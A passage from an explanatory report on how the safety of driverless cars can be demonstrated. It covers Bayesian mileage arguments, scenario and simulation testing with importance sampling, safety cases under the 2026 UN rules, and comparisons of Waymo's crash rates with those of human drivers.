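The other 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered evidence from good engineering practice and redundant design as well as testing. It found that combining these sources supports stronger claims, but often still leaves them several orders of magnitude short of ultrahigh dependability. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still considered the 1993 paper's basic message valid. They added that, contrary to a common misreading, they had never proposed a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

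Cheap computers have since made it possible to run enormous numbers of tests on emulated hardware. Littlewood and Strigini reply that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the software that marks each test as passed or failed is correct. If that software misses one real failure in a hundred million runs, another billion runs will not help.

None of this means that airliners are dangerous. In a talk to fellow specialists, Strigini (2025) described scheduled air transport as remarkably safe. He also recalled that in the 1980s, when Airbus was advertising a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight for its computerised controls, Littlewood asked how anyone had established that the controls met this requirement.

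### Starting from a partial belief

A Bayesian calculation includes what engineers knew about the car before it drove, which the 275-million-mile calculation leaves out. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results to get a posterior.

The usual method needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and no assessor can defend all of those. Arbitrary details of the prior can determine the result when there have been no failures or only one, though they would hardly matter after thousands of failures, because the data would outweigh them.

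In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs that they can justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to driverless cars with two such beliefs. The first is a confidence θ that the car meets an engineering goal ε, set at a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, or 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. The second is that no car can have a death rate below some floor, because tyres and engines occasionally fail whatever the software does.

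Infinitely many priors fit these two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. Suppose the claim is that the car's death rate is no higher than the human rate p, and nobody has died in n miles. The worst prior then puts all its probability on two possible death rates.

It puts the favourable share, θ, exactly at the goal ε. Any better rate would make the clean record slightly more likely, and so raise confidence. The remaining share, 1 − θ, goes just above p. A car there fails the claim, but by so little that clean miles are slow to rule it out. A much more dangerous car would be easy to rule out, because it would probably have killed someone already. The assessor's confidence in the claim after n clean miles is then at least:

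θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets the goal starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 to reach 95%. Over n miles without a failure, those odds grow by a factor of e^((p−ε)n). The assessor needs a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor with only 10% confidence starts at 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

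Zhao and colleagues report those two distances. The other figures below are calculated from their formula and their floor of one death per million billion miles.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 80% | 144 million | 1.63 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
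| 95% | None | 1.49 billion |

An assessor who is undecided about whether the system meets the goal needs almost the same test distance as RAND's. An assessor who is already 95% sure that it does needs no road test, because a system that meets the goal also meets the weaker claim. So when the assessor starts out 90% sure, most of the reduction in distance comes from that prior confidence, and the 69 million miles only raise confidence from 90% to 95%.

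One death multiplies the distance that assessor needs by more than 20. With a death on record, the least favourable assumption is that a good car's death rate is at the floor rather than at the goal. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death counts heavily against the car being good. The floor in this example is so low that the whole United States, where people drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, would have one road death in more than 300 years.

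Most of the extra miles required after the death come from this choice. With a floor of one death per 100 billion miles, which still seems optimistic for tyres and engines, the requirement would fall from 1.56 billion miles to about 710 million. If the assessor could justify assuming that the good car's death rate exactly equals the goal, about 500 million would be enough.

The same floor produces a strange result in a longer test. After 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues require 79 billion miles to show that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, against about 6 billion with ordinary priors. Yet 43 deaths in 79 billion miles is about one-twentieth of the human rate. They defend the extra distance as serving public safety. They also say that an assessor who can justify further beliefs will get less pessimistic answers, and a realistic floor seems an easy belief to add.

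In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, an earlier version of the work, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out that after a death the company would probably have to redesign the car, which could make the old data obsolete. The one-death column applies only if the company attributes the death to chance and leaves the car unchanged.

For less dangerous machines, the method requires distances that a small company could drive. If a farm or factory vehicle has a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, 90% prior confidence that it meets the goal supports a claim of one failure in 1,000 miles after about 830 miles without a failure. The n ≈ 3/p rule requires about 3,000 miles for the same claim.

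### What could justify the prior

Before a large neural network has driven anywhere, 90% confidence in it would be hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues seek that confidence in a separate safety subsystem, a simple program without machine learning that can bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a program by conventional methods. They can then take the fraction of similar programs, verified in the same way, that turned out to have no dangerous faults after years of use, and lower it somewhat to be cautious. Simulated driving without failures could raise the figure again, to the extent that the simulator can be trusted.

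A critic could object that the records needed to calculate the historical fraction mostly don't exist. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting evidence on how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. Without such records, the 90% is a personal judgement, and the person making it may work for the company that wants to launch the car.

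The proposed subsystem may also be too complex for the argument to hold. Waymo's onboard checking layer, for instance, is AI-based, and stopping a car is not always safe. A backup's performance also depends on which emergencies the main software gets the car into, so retraining the main software can make the backup perform worse even if the backup hasn't changed.

These objections are strong against 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, a figure Zhao and colleagues use as an illustration, not an estimate for any real car. They are weaker against the method itself, because an assessor who uses it must at least write that confidence down. A regulator who applies the 275-million-mile rule can hold the same optimistic belief without stating it.

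Assessors can also misuse the method by reusing the worst-case prior for one question to answer another. The prior that gives the least confidence in a bound differs from the prior that gives the highest expected number of deaths. Zhao and colleagues show that swapping them makes the result too optimistic, even though the assessor believes it is cautious.

### New software and new cities

So far the car has stayed the same throughout the test. Now suppose that Version A has driven 69 million clean miles and the company releases Version B. Engineers have good reasons to think B is no worse, and Zhao and colleagues represent this as a confidence φ. They then find the worst prior for both versions together, which contains three possibilities. With θ at 90% and φ at 99%, these are:

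- Both versions meet the goal, with a starting weight of 0.89.
- Both are just worse than human drivers, with a weight of 0.10.
- A is nearly perfect and B is just worse than human drivers, with a weight of 0.01.

A's clean miles reduce the weight of the second possibility by more than half, because a car that bad might well have killed someone by then. They don't reduce the weight of the third, in which A was always going to have a clean record. That 1% doubt is enough to lower confidence in B below 95%, and B needs about 19 million clean miles of its own to bring it back to that level.

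If the company is only 80% confident that the update did no harm, B needs about 170 million, more than twice what A needed from scratch. B needs more because the calculation for A started from a 90% belief that A met a very demanding goal, while the one for B starts from the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A.

With 80% confidence in the update, more miles on A help little. By the same formula, raising A's clean record from 69 million to 270 million miles would still leave B needing about 160 million. Eventually, further miles on A increase the requirement, because they make it more likely that A was exceptional. With 99% confidence in the update, about 93 million miles on A would let B start without any new testing. An assessor who wants to apply an old record to new software therefore gains more from evidence about the update than from extra miles on the old version.

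Repeated updates make it harder to prove that failures are rare. If a company is 99% confident that each of 20 updates made the car no worse, and these judgements are independent, it can be only 82% confident that none of them made the car worse. A later update may fix the problem, but the company would need evidence of that too.

Test fleets have often reported disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over, and the number per mile has fallen over the years. Zhao and colleagues warn against using this trend as evidence of safety. Test drivers take over unnecessarily when they distrust the car, and may react too late when they trust it too much. Even a real downward trend doesn't mean that every update is an improvement. Cars on the road run the latest update, and if it is worse, a forecast based on older data won't reflect that until failures start to appear.

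The same mathematics applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city, where φ is the confidence that the new streets are no more dangerous for it. Some caution is warranted, because Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study in which Austin was the only one of four cities where Waymo's cars crashed more often than human drivers.

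### Applying the rule to a real fleet

Waymo had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation. That does not necessarily mean the company has now run the test. The table shows how much Waymo's mileage in each area could prove if nobody had died in any crash involving these cars. It gives the lowest death rate that such a record could support with 95% confidence.

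| Area | Miles to June 2026 | Deaths per 100 million miles, upper limit | Compared with the 2013 US rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 3.3 | 3 times |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 3.6 | 3.3 times |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 4.5 | 4.1 times |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 14.2 | 13 times |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 34.7 | 32 times |
| All five | 271.3 million | 1.1 | About equal |

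Only the total comes near the human benchmark, and adding the areas' miles together is valid only if the cars have the same failure rate everywhere. The calculation also assumes that this rate stayed constant over time, although the total includes miles from many software versions. Attributing all 271 million miles to the version now on the road therefore requires an argument that no update raised the failure rate.

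RAND's benchmark is also a poor match for Waymo's driving. It covers all American roads and vehicles, including rural highways and motorcycles, whereas Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). If human drivers on those roads kill fewer people per mile than the national average, the cars must drive more miles to show that they are as safe.

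The remaining assumption is that miles are independent, which may not hold for cars that share software. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the conservative method to cases where an assessor suspects that failures come in clusters. They find that miles without failures raise the assessor's confidence at first but can eventually lower it.

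A car with a fault that never shows up in ordinary conditions, but causes one crash after another once triggered, could drive for years without a failure. As the clean record grows, the assessor has to take the possibility of such a fault more seriously, along with other explanations such as easy routes or unrecorded failures. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who assumes the tests are independent can claim with 99% confidence that the system fails less than about once in 21,000 uses. If the assessor starts with a 0.35% probability that failures cluster, the claim weakens to less than once in ten uses.

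An assessor can avoid this worst case with evidence that rules out the pessimistic explanations, for instance by checking that the routes included difficult conditions. A few isolated failures also help, because they show that the system's failures don't all come in long runs. Confidence can then grow towards certainty again, but only after a great many more miles without a failure.

Deaths are too rare for a company to use them to test each city and software version separately, but injuries may be common enough. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so even with two injuries in Atlanta's 8.6 million miles, a fleet could show with 95% confidence that its injury rate was lower than the human average. To claim that it also causes fewer deaths, the company would have to show that its injury crashes are no more likely to be fatal than those of human drivers.

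## Scenario tests, simulation and the safety case

Because most test miles are uneventful, developers try to get around the mileage problem by creating emergencies on purpose. On a test track or in a simulator, they can make another driver cut in front of the car a hundred times without anyone getting hurt.

A scenario is a description of one traffic situation that testers can repeat and vary. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cut-in with only two numbers: the gap between the cars when another driver starts to move into the lane, and the difference between their speeds. Each pair of numbers gives a different test case. A scenario library is a collection of such descriptions, which developers compile from crash records, standards and recordings of ordinary driving.

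The team, mostly from the University of Michigan, proposes two tests that outside assessors could run without seeing a car's software. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a human driving test and checks a list of skills one at a time. The Driving Intelligence Test runs the car through whole trips in simulated traffic and estimates how often it crashes.

### Choosing the test cases

For the cut-in, the team extracted 11,701 examples from a public dataset of recorded driving to learn which gaps and speeds occur. They then ranked test cases by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a crash. High-risk cases need harder braking than about 99% of the recorded drivers used. The team left out trivial cases and those that no recorded driver could have handled, and concentrated the remaining tests on high-risk cases.

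This produced 36 cases. The team ran each one three times because learned software may behave differently from run to run. A collision in any run means the car fails the skill.

Thirty-six cases cannot cover every gap and speed, so Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. They extend the result to a smaller range of similar cases when the case is harder. They calculate a confidence level from these ranges, but the 95% confidence in the cut-in example depends on their assumption that the chance of a hidden failure within a range is zero. To keep the test easy to stage, they also assume that the driver cutting in holds a constant speed and never reacts, whereas a real driver might see the car and pull back.

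### Making rare crashes common

Scenario tests can show that a car handles a listed situation, but not how often it will crash in ordinary traffic. To estimate that, testers can simulate many trips among realistic human drivers and count the crashes. A good car rarely crashes, so plain simulation, like road testing, needs a very large number of miles to record enough crashes for a reliable estimate.

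Importance sampling is a way to reduce the number of runs. Let p(x) be the probability of a particular trip x in ordinary traffic, and let I(x) be 1 if the car crashes on that trip and 0 if it doesn't. The tester draws trips from a different distribution, q(x), in which dangerous trips are common, and corrects for this in the average:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

If the simulator makes a crash 10,000 times more likely than it would be on the road, that crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash.

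Suppose the true rate is one crash in a million trips, and the tester wants to estimate it with a typical error of 10%. Random counts vary by about the square root of their average, so the tester needs about 100 crashes, which would vary by about ten. Plain simulation needs about 100 million trips to produce them. If importance sampling raises the frequency of crashes to one in a hundred trips, and every crash has the same weight, about 10,000 trips are enough.

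The saving depends on a good choice of q. At each moment of a trip, the Michigan simulator multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre a nearby driver might make next by the probability that a crash would follow, and adds up the results for each vehicle. The simulator then makes the vehicle with the highest total more likely to do something dangerous, while the others drive normally. The weight of the trip is the product of all the corrections along the way.

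The tested car's responses are not known in advance, so the simulator estimates the probability of a crash using a model of a human driver in the car's place. This directs the search towards situations that are dangerous for human drivers. A driverless car may also fail in situations that people handle easily, and this method does not specifically make those situations more common.

The effect on the estimate can be large. Suppose half of a car's crashes come from cut-ins, which the simulator makes common, and half come from a fault in how it handles temporary traffic lights, which appear only at their natural frequency. In 10,000 trips, the chance of seeing at least one traffic-light crash is about 0.5%. The tester will therefore nearly always report about half the true crash rate, with an apparent error of about 10%. If a traffic-light crash does occur, it counts as a whole crash and makes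 the estimate about a hundred times too high. The formula gives the right answer on average over many repetitions, but a tester who uses it once will probably get a figure that is too low.

### The Michigan results

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, as their main test subject. They tested it for city driving in daylight and good weather, with a speed limit of 30 mph. In simulation, it failed eight of 14 skills and passed six: responding to a cut-in, following another car, handling a car that drifts over from the next lane, stopping at a pedestrian crossing, passing a stopped vehicle and obeying traffic lights.

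| Skill failed | Test cases | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to someone crossing away from a marked crossing | 33 | 79% |
| Responding to an oncoming car that enters the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Responding to a left-turning car | 99 | 56% |
| Responding to a car that joins a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Joining a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Responding to a right-turning car | 72 | 3% |
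| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% |

The percentages would be much lower in ordinary traffic, because the team chose many cases for their difficulty. The pass mark also hides large differences. Autoware failed the left turn because of seven collisions in 273 runs, but hit the person crossing away from a marked crossing in 78 of 99. Some of its passes came from excessive caution. About 81% of the time it over-reacted to the car cutting in, and on a real road that could get it rear-ended.

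The team then ran about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, the university's test track, which has roundabouts, traffic lights and a stretch of main road. They estimated that Autoware crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times the rate of human drivers in Michigan, who crash about once every 333,000 miles. Autoware crashed this often even though the team bypassed its perception and gave it the exact position of every other road user.

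This is poor evidence about commercial robotaxis, and Liu and colleagues note that Autoware may not match systems such as Waymo's. It is also an easy test of importance sampling. A car that crashes every 330 miles would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, which a computer could simulate without any special method. A car as safe as a human driver would need 33 million miles to produce as many. Testing the method on such a car would better show whether it finds enough of the rare failures.

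The simulated trips revealed faults that no one had listed. In one small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path when another car edged in, hit a software error and got stuck. The team reported the bug, and the developers fixed it. Autoware also did not yield its right of way when aggressive drivers entered a roundabout, which led to several crashes. At a junction, it stopped in the middle of a left turn to let another car through, because its prediction software did not account for the other car's red light.

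The roundabout bug appeared only when the two cars were in a very specific position relative to each other, not every time a car joined. This is a problem for the competency test, which relies on a pass in one case extending to similar cases. Testers could have run many roundabout cases on either side of that position without finding the bug.

On the physical track, the team tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software. They used a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five with the dummy car turning left across its path and five with the child crossing the road. But a car that fails in a quarter of similar situations would have about a 6% chance of passing ten chosen at random. The team presents these runs as a demonstration that the method works on a real car,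 not as an assessment of Tesla.

Liu and colleagues also drove a Lincoln running Autoware around the track among virtual vehicles. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. They think a more proactive manoeuvre could have avoided the crash, but a count of at-fault crashes might leave it out because the Lincoln had the right of way.

### What the simulator leaves out

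The 14 skills cover types of collision that made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. They don't cover the types that made up the rest, and a car can also have a covered type of crash for a reason nobody anticipated. Adding scenarios helps, but someone has to decide which ones to leave out. In May 2026, UN experts discussed whether to include animals in the new rules' definition of road users. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, but some experts wondered whether including animals would mean cars had to respond to insects.

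Simulated people are another weakness. Drivers in recorded data rarely crash, so the Michigan team adds human error by making each simulated driver occasionally ignore one of the six nearest road users. They adjust the frequency of these errors until the simulated crashes resemble real ones. The simulation then produces 2.93 crashes per million miles, very close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records, but the tuning makes this match weaker evidence that the simulation is realistic. The match also involves only human drivers, so it doesn't show how people would react to a driverless car that stops for no visible reason.

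The team avoided simulating sensors by bypassing Autoware's perception. This would not work for a car with a single end-to-end network, which has no separate stage where testers could insert a list of objects. They would have to generate camera images, including the glare of a low sun or the spray from a lorry. If the simulated glare is milder than real glare, the car may pass a test that it would fail on the road. Liu and colleagues name sensor inputs and human behaviour as the two main gaps between their simulation and reality.

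### Building a safety case

Developers combine the results of these tests in a safety case. They make a claim, explain why certain facts would establish it, and supply evidence for those facts.

A developer might claim that a driverless car travelling at 30 mph will stop before it reaches the woman with an umbrella who steps into the road 30 metres ahead. The developer might then divide that claim into three smaller ones.

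| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects her at 30 metres | This leaves 30 metres in which to stop | Detection results for recorded pedestrians |
| It starts braking within half a second | It travels about 7 metres in that time | Computer logs from track tests |
| It then stops within 13 metres | It uses 20 metres in all, so 10 metres remain | Braking tests on a dry track |

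A reviewer can now question each part of the argument. The recordings may include very few people with umbrellas. The braking tests were on a dry track, but people usually use umbrellas in the rain. If a wet road reduces braking from 7 to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 29 metres to stop, and the margin shrinks from ten metres to less than one. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who steps out from behind a van 12 metres away.

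The developer could add wet-road tests and a rule that the car slows to 20 mph beside parked vans, a speed from which it could stop in about ten metres on a dry road. It could instead narrow the claim to dry weather. The safety case shows more clearly than a list of test results would that the evidence and the claim concerned different conditions. But it offers no protection if the reviewer knows too little about brakes or neural networks to ask the right questions.

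### How the UN rules use the safety case

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the two versions of the UN rules that governments adopted on 24 June 2026. Both versions share a technical core built around the safety case. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea, where an authority approves a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Countries that apply the regulation accept one another's approvals. The period for objections runs until the end of January 2027.

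Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. It has no force in a country until that country writes it into its own law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, says each signatory is expected to begin that process, and to give written reasons if it cannot adopt the rules. China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

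Besides submitting an argument, a manufacturer must have a safety management system, according to Sidley's account of the January 2026 draft. This system is the set of procedures by which the company controls risk from development until long after the sale. People inside and outside the company audit it periodically. The manufacturer also tests the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Authorities assess whether the simulation is credible, and they can ask for demonstrations or further tests.

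The manufacturer must then monitor the cars in service, report serious events to the authorities and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. Each car carries a recorder, the DSSAD, to help with this. If cars keep meeting a hazard that the manufacturer treated as negligible in the safety case, it should find out and have to correct the argument.

The draft also provides for an independent review of the safety case, and for confirmatory tests if a country wants them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers some of the requirements too detailed. It objects in particular to requiring companies to document the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation tools. Checking staff qualifications does seem a less direct way to test a simulator than comparing its predictions with what happens on a track.

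### Who checks the argument

A manufacturer writes the safety case and also proposes how to judge it. The manufacturer selects the scenarios, builds or buys the simulator, and explains what it means by a competent and careful driver. The Michigan results show how misleading even an honest selection of scenarios could be. If Autoware's developers had chosen only the six skills that the software passed, they could have reported 858 runs without a collision, even though it crashes about every 330 miles in simulated traffic.

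The draft does not specify how many scenarios are enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that a company could therefore face endless demands for more testing. Two authorities could also disagree about how much testing is enough, just as they could about the competent driver.

Outsiders check the manufacturer's work. Under the UN rules, regulators audit the scenario analysis to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech. A competent auditor would ask why a safety case for city driving contained no left turns. The auditor can also compare the manufacturer's predictions with later events. A manufacturer that predicted one hard-braking incident per 10,000 miles and then reported ten over the same distance would need to explain the difference.

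Audits only help if the auditors have enough skill and independence. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that the draft doesn't specify the reviewers' qualifications, how often audits take place, or whether a reviewer may work for the manufacturer. It prefers to allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the company. It also argues that no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft envisages. The carmakers have an interest here, because they want American regulators to concentrate on cars already in service instead of approving them beforehand. But if they are right about capacity, outside review will be weak in its first years, and governments would do better to hire and train assessors than to drop it.

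The rules also need revision. In September 2026, British officials listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no method of assessment, and assessments that match no requirement. Japan asked how the rules should treat end-to-end networks, whose failures are hard to reproduce or trace to a cause. These papers, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, are part of a second phase of work on the rules. With an end-to-end network, an assessor could not examine detection and braking separately, as the umbrella example requires, and would have to rely more on tests of the whole car.

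The Netherlands proposed that regulators audit how a company manages its AI, including its data, training and testing, so that they do not have to reapprove a model after every update. This would save authorities a lot of work, but the quality of the audit would matter even more, because a well-run company can still release a bad update.

Field data are harder for a manufacturer to shape, but they arrive only after the cars have exposed people to risk. The European Commission has therefore studied warning signs that occur more often than crashes. Its researchers used recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When they compared a crash with a stretch of normal driving, they could identify the crash about 88% of the time from the distance to the vehicle ahead and about 83% of the time from the estimated time to collision. These indicators could reveal a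 problem early, but they may need different thresholds for driverless cars, since a computer that reacts faster than a person might follow more closely without being more dangerous.

Military testers also face an enemy who looks for gaps in their tests. Many of them believe that no test campaign can cover every context in which an autonomous weapon may have to decide. For example, twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark, whether civilians are nearby and whether someone is jamming the radio, combine into more than a million contexts. At ten trials a day, testers would need 287 years to try each once.

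Importance sampling is less useful for weapons than for road vehicles, because it requires p(x), the natural frequency of each situation, and an enemy who discovers what confuses a weapon can make that situation common. A good record against one opponent may therefore be little evidence of how the weapon will perform against the next. Commanders can limit a weapon to contexts that testers have covered, but they need a way to recognise when the context has changed.

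## The safety record in service

Once a fleet is carrying passengers, analysts can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers on the same streets. They need the number of crashes and the miles driven for each group. The difficulty is counting the same things for both.

### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

Crash counts are the hardest part of comparing robotaxis with human drivers. Robotaxi companies must report even small scrapes to the American government, while human drivers often leave them unreported. The government estimates that police never hear about 32% of crashes that injure someone. Analysts can correct for this by dividing the human count of injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. They can also exclude the fleet's trivial crashes, or count only crashes that people usually report, such as those that set off an airbag.

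Comparisons of crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. They have had one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A driverless car that hits a car from outside its fleet after 100 miles has the same rate of crashed vehicles as those two people. Comparing that rate with their one crash per 200 miles would wrongly make the driverless car look twice as dangerous.

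For the denominator of the crash rate, the company counts its own miles and highway departments estimate everyone else's. Both rates should cover the same cities and types of road, so if the fleet stays off motorways, the analyst removes motorway crashes and miles from the human data. Dense districts within a city usually have more crashes per mile, so Waymo weights the human rate by how much its cars drive in each district.

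### The federal reporting order

The American data come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives the best account of how researchers can use these reports.

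At first the order covered any physical contact. One company filed a report because its car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 raised the threshold for property damage to roughly the level at which people must call the police. Critics warned that less reporting would make malfunctions harder to spot, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy defended the change as an efficiency measure.

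The amendment makes comparisons with human drivers easier, but a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 may reflect only the new threshold. Counts of injuries and airbag deployments are safer to compare over time, because companies must still report all of them.

### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo's latest release covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company publishes percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts in the first three rows are calculated from those figures.

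| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |

The 95% reduction is therefore based on three crashes, about one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Chance alone could easily have produced one crash or eight instead of three, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The count may also rise, because Waymo adds a crash to this category only after obtaining the police report.

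Waymo's summary does not show whether any of the three crashes killed someone. The company combines deaths with serious injuries and says it hasn't driven far enough to test deaths separately, which is consistent with the earlier mileage calculation. The limited mileage is a reason not to publish a percentage for deaths, but Waymo could still publish the count. Waymo lists the federal report number for each crash, so outsiders can look crashes up individually. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of any highly automated vehicle in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024.

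The 82% reduction in injury crashes includes a correction for unreported human crashes. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%. The other two headline figures are not corrected this way, so they are probably slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

Part of the reduction could come from the risk subsidy described earlier, since Waymo's cars are newer than average. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo tested this by comparing insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims for people driving recent models. Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than this group, and 92% fewer than a group that included drivers of older cars. The age of human drivers' cars therefore explains little of the difference. No comparable benchmark exists for people who are always sober and attentive, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

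### The insurance institute's check

Teoh and colleagues used the same federal reports but decided for themselves which crashes to count. They started with 1,692 reports filed between July 2021 and December 2024, which described 977 incidents because companies often file several reports on one crash. They removed incidents on private property, incidents with a human driving, and events that weren't crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. They also dropped two incidents that lacked a usable description, which left 736.

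The three researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver. Waymo's driverless cars had driven about 50 million miles in total. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, excluding motorways.

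| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

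The Austin result is based on only two crashes, too few to judge Waymo's safety there. The true crash rate could be anywhere from far below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The 68% reduction depends heavily on leaving out minor crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the final sample of 736. Counting all of them would put their crash rate 83% above the human rate, so raw totals from the federal database are misleading. If the team had counted only the definite cases, the reduction would have been 88%.

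As a check, the team searched the federal data for signs of police involvement. They found them in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of those they had left out. They conclude that their method, if anything, overstates the cars' crash rate. The percentages don't support that, because the team left out 577 crashes, and 16% of those is about 92. If the same shares apply to Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, not 64, and the reduction would be about 59%. Bystanders may be quicker to call the police about a robotaxi, so this estimate could understate the reduction. By any of these estimates, Waymo's cars crashed less than half as often as human drivers.

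For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found an overall reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. But for San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give a human benchmark of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo gives 6.71.

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two benchmarks. In San Francisco, the same correction would raise Teoh and colleagues' benchmark from 1.27 to only about 1.9, and geography probably explains most of the remaining difference. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the parts where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach is better in principle, since its cars work in dense streets, but it has a large effect on the overall result because San Francisco supplies more than half of the 1,024 injury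 crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers. If the San Francisco benchmark covered the wider area, with the same correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 71%.

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury count, because fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes. Waymo responds that an empty car can still injure people outside it, and that airbag crashes, whose number doesn't depend on whether anyone is inside, fell by as much as injury crashes did.

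Teoh and colleagues criticize the federal data more than the cars. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. The reports don't distinguish between a person who steers a car remotely and one who only advises it. Companies use vague phrases such as "minor damage" and have blacked out some descriptions. Reading every description by hand won't be practical for a much larger fleet. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues want each company to report its mileage by month and location, which would take little extra work because the cars already record it.

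### Which crashes become rarer

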